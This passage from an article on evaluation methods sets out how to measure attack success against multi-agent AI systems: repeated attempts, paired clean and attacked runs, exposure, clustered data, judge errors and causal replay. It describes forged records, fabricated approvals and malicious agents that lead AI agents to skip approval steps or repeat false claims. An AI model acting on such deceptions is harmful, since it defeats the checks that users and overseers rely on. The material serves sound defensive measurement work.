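The number of attempts matters for the same reason. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one method of getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the rival had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B 50 times,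 at a setting that made its responses very random, 83% of the requests worked at least once. In the same way, if the checker in the purchase example skips its approval step 5% of the time without any attack, it has a 40% chance of skipping it at least once in ten attempts.

It's also worth checking which cases a headline figure leaves out. Wang and Mannby report that strong models made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 runs when they read the files themselves. That total covers only selected forgeries and excludes forged notices that corrected an earlier record, which led GPT-5.6 Sol to give the wrong answer in 172 of 180 runs. This exclusion suits the paper's question, which is whether delegating to a weaker model creates new failures, but it means the total doesn't measure how well these models resist forgeries in general.

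Averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), where one model attacks another over several turns, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.9% of its contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 16.8%. But in repeated tests of a scenario about protecting a secret, Opus lost 30 of 60 and Gemini lost 3. In another scenario, with a false claim of authority, Opus lost none and Gemini lost 26, so a different mix of scenarios could reverse the overall ranking.

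Results are safer to compare when they come from one study that applies the same definitions throughout. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) does this for four frameworks, including LangChain and AutoGen. In one of its tests, an untrusted message contains a fabricated reviewer's approval, similar to the false claim in the purchase example. Because the frameworks differ in several ways, the results can show which one resists the attack better but not which feature is responsible.

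### A form for the result

Yang and colleagues recommend labelling the rate with its unit (such as "per-run" or "per-message"), defining the success event, and reporting ordinary task performance separately. The form below includes these and a few other items, filled in for an invented example in which the evaluator runs 200 different purchases, each once without the attack and once with it.

| Item | Entry |
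|---|---|
| Unit | A pair of runs of the same purchase, one clean and one attacked |
| Eligible cases | All 200 purchases, each above 5,000 dollars |
| Attempts | One attacked run per purchase |
| Success event | The checker tells the buyer to go ahead without logging an approval |
| Result | 10 clean runs and 52 attacked runs, a rise of 21 percentage points (95% interval: 14.7 to 27.3) |
| Exposure | The altered message entered the checker's context in 140 attacked runs, where the rise was 30 points |
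| Verification method | A program searches the approval log |
| Task success | 160 clean runs and 156 attacked runs |

The form should also name the model behind each agent and link to the threat model.

### Deriving the figures

The totals of 10 and 52 don't show how the pairs changed, so the evaluator needs to count those separately:

| | Skips approval when attacked | Logs approval when attacked | Total |
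|---|---|---|---|
| Skips approval when clean | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Logs approval when clean | 46 | 144 | 190 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

Give each pair a score of +1 if the checker skips approval only in the attacked run, −1 if it skips it only in the clean run, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the rise:

$$\frac{46-4}{200} = 0.21$$

For the interval, we need to know how much the scores vary. Fifty pairs have a score of +1 or −1, so the average squared score is 50/200 = 0.25. The variance is this figure minus the square of the average, and dividing it by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the standard error:

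$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25-0.21^2}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 6.3 points, which gives 14.7 to 27.3.

This approximation is reasonable with 50 changed pairs but not with five or six. For small numbers, the exact McNemar test, which Wang and Mannby use, is a better check for whether the attack had any effect. If the attack made no difference, each changed pair would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 46 to 4 would be less than one in a billion.

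Task success fell from 80% to 78%. To calculate an interval for this fall, an evaluator also needs to know how many purchases changed outcome between the clean and attacked runs. If 14 succeeded only in the clean run and 10 only in the attacked run, the interval would extend from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 2.8, so the attack might have had no effect on task success. An evaluator who counted only correct purchases that became wrong under attack would instead report an attack success rate of 14/160, or about 9%.

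### When to count only exposed runs

In the 140 pairs where the altered message reached the checker, 44 have a skipped approval only under attack and 2 only in the clean run. The rise is (44 − 2)/140 = 30 percentage points, with an interval of about 22 to 38. In the other 60 pairs, 2 have a skipped approval only under attack and 2 only in the clean run, so the rise is zero. The overall rise is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the pairs, which is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 0 = 21 points.

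Limiting the comparison to the 140 pairs is valid if the checker's behaviour doesn't affect which messages arrive. This holds, for example, if the software drops messages above a certain length and does so for the same purchases in the clean runs. But if the checker has to open a shared board to see the message, exposure depends on how careful the checker is, so the evaluator should use only pairs in which the checker opened the board in both runs.

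Another way to estimate the effect on exposed runs is to divide the overall rise by the exposure rate, which gives 21/0.7 = 30 points. This works even if careful checkers are more likely to be exposed. It assumes that an unread message has no effect, so the whole rise comes from the exposed runs.

The 60 unexposed pairs help test that assumption. If approvals had fallen in these pairs too, the false claim might have reached the checker by a route the evaluator wasn't logging. The outcome changed in four pairs, two in each direction, which is reassuring, but the interval is 6.5 points either way, so it doesn't rule out a small effect.

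Exposed-only attack success rates, which cover only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent, are harder to compare across models. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) reports such rates for Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol. The task reached the malicious agent less often with Qwen because it more often returned an answer before other agents had seen the task. The two models' rates may therefore cover different kinds of tasks. A model that rarely passes work on could have a high exposed-only rate but fewer successful attacks overall.

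### Agents and rounds are not independent samples

If each of the 200 attacked runs has four honest agents and five rounds, the evaluator has 4,000 records of whether an agent acted on the false claim, but far fewer independent observations. If the checker acts on the claim in round 2, it will probably do so again in round 3, and the buyer may act on it because the checker did.

A standard formula estimates how many independent records the data are worth:

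$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

N is the total number of records, m is the number per run, and ρ is the correlation between records from the same run. With N = 4,000, m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the data carry as much information as about 381 independent records. Treating all 4,000 as independent would make the interval about 3.2 times too narrow. If ρ were 1, all the records in a run would be identical, and the data would carry only as much information as 200 independent records.

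The same problem arises when several systems answer the same questions. In one set of tests, Wang and Mannby report 553 harmful revisions in 900 runs, which came from five combinations of models that each answered the same 180 questions. Failure rates ranged from 51% to 82% across the combinations. Calculating an interval as if there were 900 separate questions would be a mistake.

The simplest solution is to resample whole runs, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

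1. Draw 200 pairs at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some pairs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep everything in a pair together, including both runs and all their agents and rounds.
3. Recalculate the rise, or whatever other measure is of interest.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If each purchase is run several times, the evaluator should resample whole purchases and keep each one's runs together, because a hundred runs of one purchase are mostly evidence about that purchase. Shahriyar and colleagues resample their 64 tasks this way. Repeated runs are still useful, since Wang and Mannby found that two measurements of the same question disagreed 13.0% of the time.

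Tasks can also be related to each other. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business data without an attacker. Many of its tasks are reworded versions of the same scenario, so it computes its intervals by resampling the 146 underlying scenarios. If the 200 purchases were really 40 orders in five wordings each, and scores for the same order had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen from 14.7–27.3 to about 11.7–30.3.

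### Checking the judge against people

A program can find a missing log entry, so the constructed example needs no judge. Other questions, such as whether the checker treated the claim as true, usually require a language model to read the trace. If α is the true rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge will on average report

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

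The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% had scored the 200 purchases, the measured rate would be about 9% instead of 5% for the clean runs, and about 27% instead of 26% for the attacked runs. The measured rise would be about 18 points instead of 21.

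The problem is worse if the judge makes different errors in clean and attacked runs. This is quite possible because the attacked traces contain the false claim, which the judge also reads. If the FPR were 15% in attacked runs, the measured rise would be 25 points. With the same judge, an attack that had no effect would seem to cause a rise of 9.5 points.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors raise or lower the measured attack success rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems, and attacks on both succeed 50% of the time. The measured success rate is 60% for one system, because the judge mistakes more failed attacks for successes than the reverse, and 46% for the other, because it mistakes more successful attacks for failures.

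To validate a judge, people should label samples of clean and attacked runs without knowing which is which or what the judge decided. At least two people should label some of the same runs. If they often disagree, the success event probably needs a clearer definition. The evaluator then calculates the TPR and FPR separately for clean and attacked runs, and for each model and type of attack. Successes may be rare in clean runs, so a random sample might contain too few to estimate the TPR. Even with 50 real successes, of which the judge recognises 45, the TPR could plausibly be between 79% and 96%.

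With these rates, the evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The interval for the corrected rate should include the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR, for example by resampling the human labels along with the runs.

### What a trace can prove about cause

A full trace shows what the checker read and what it did next, but not whether what it read caused what it did. Of the 20 full-trace works in the audit by Yang and colleagues, only Agent-BOM reports an explicit dependency graph, which links each event to the earlier events it drew on. For example, the graph might link an approval to the message an agent read before writing it. These links narrow down the possible causes, but an agent may ignore a message in its context. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the path by replaying the run or removing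 part of it.

Wang and Mannby provide an example of the difference. In Claude Code, a product for software development, they had Claude Opus 5 delegate file reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the forgeries lacked a reference number that every genuine record had. When Opus read the files itself, it noticed the missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus gave the wrong answer in 21 of the 96 runs where Haiku mentioned it (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where Haiku did not (64%).

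The missing warning seems to have misled Opus, but Wang and Mannby rightly describe the finding as an association. Haiku chose what to report, so the cases in which it left out the warning may have differed in other ways. With another forgery, leaving out the warning made no statistically significant difference.

They also varied whether the final agent could see the original record. In a simulated chain, an attacker deceived one agent, which then reported to another. Without the record, the five models tested as the final agent were wrong in 95% to 98% of cases. With it, they were never wrong in 780 cases, even though the agent before them was still deceived. This is much stronger evidence that access to the record matters, at least in the simulation. In the coding product, requiring a quotation from the original record reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40, but a simple warning that the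 files might be unreliable reduced them to 1 in 40, so restoring the record is not the only way to reduce errors.

The same approach works for the purchase example. Suppose the altered message also names a fraudulent supplier, and the evaluator thinks the buyer ordered from that supplier because the checker gave the go-ahead. The evaluator restores the state just before the buyer reads the checker's message and replaces the go-ahead with an objection that the checker wrote in another run. If the buyer orders from the fraudulent supplier in 18 of 20 replays with the go-ahead and 2 of 20 with the objection, that is good evidence for the claimed path.

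If the number stays at 18, the go-ahead may still have been enough to cause the order. The buyer might have read the same false claim in shared notes, so that either source alone would have led to the order. The evaluator should then remove each source separately and both together, because removing them only one at a time could make both look harmless.

### Which models the results cover

Many of the best-known results are for models that are now old:

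| Release of the newest models tested | Examples |
|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2025 | Agent-in-the-Middle, MAST, TAMAS, ACIArena |
| August 2025 to spring 2026 | PEAR, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, *Be Careful Who You Trust*, *Mind Viruses* |
| Since mid-2026 | Wang and Mannby, *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* |

Attack success rates can change a lot from one version of a model to the next. In one test in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, the rate was 83% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for GPT-5.4, and it fell from 69% for Claude 4.5 to zero for Claude 4.6. According to the logs, Claude 4.6 visited at least the first of the attacker's websites in every trial, so the zero isn't because it never encountered the attack. But the attack used recognisable tricks, and a subtler version might succeed more often.

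Results since mid-2026 show that newer models are still vulnerable in some settings. When Opus 5 delegated to Haiku 4.5, the system gave the attacker's answer in 20 of 180 runs with one forgery and 75 of 180 with another. When Opus 5 delegated to another copy of itself, neither forgery worked. An evaluation should therefore name the model behind every agent, since a system led by a new model can still depend on an older one.

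With gpt-6.1-sol, two of the attacks in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* always succeeded once the task reached the malicious agent. This is unsurprising, because the malicious agent could determine the output itself. In a more informative attack, the malicious agent passed false information to another agent. This usually worked, but sometimes the other agent noticed that the information was false and answered correctly.

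There seem to be no published results yet for message tampering on models released since mid-2026. *MemoryDojo* tests GPT-5.6-Luna as a single agent, the conformity study that includes GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 uses invented participants, and *Argo-Bench* includes GPT-6 Astra but no attack.
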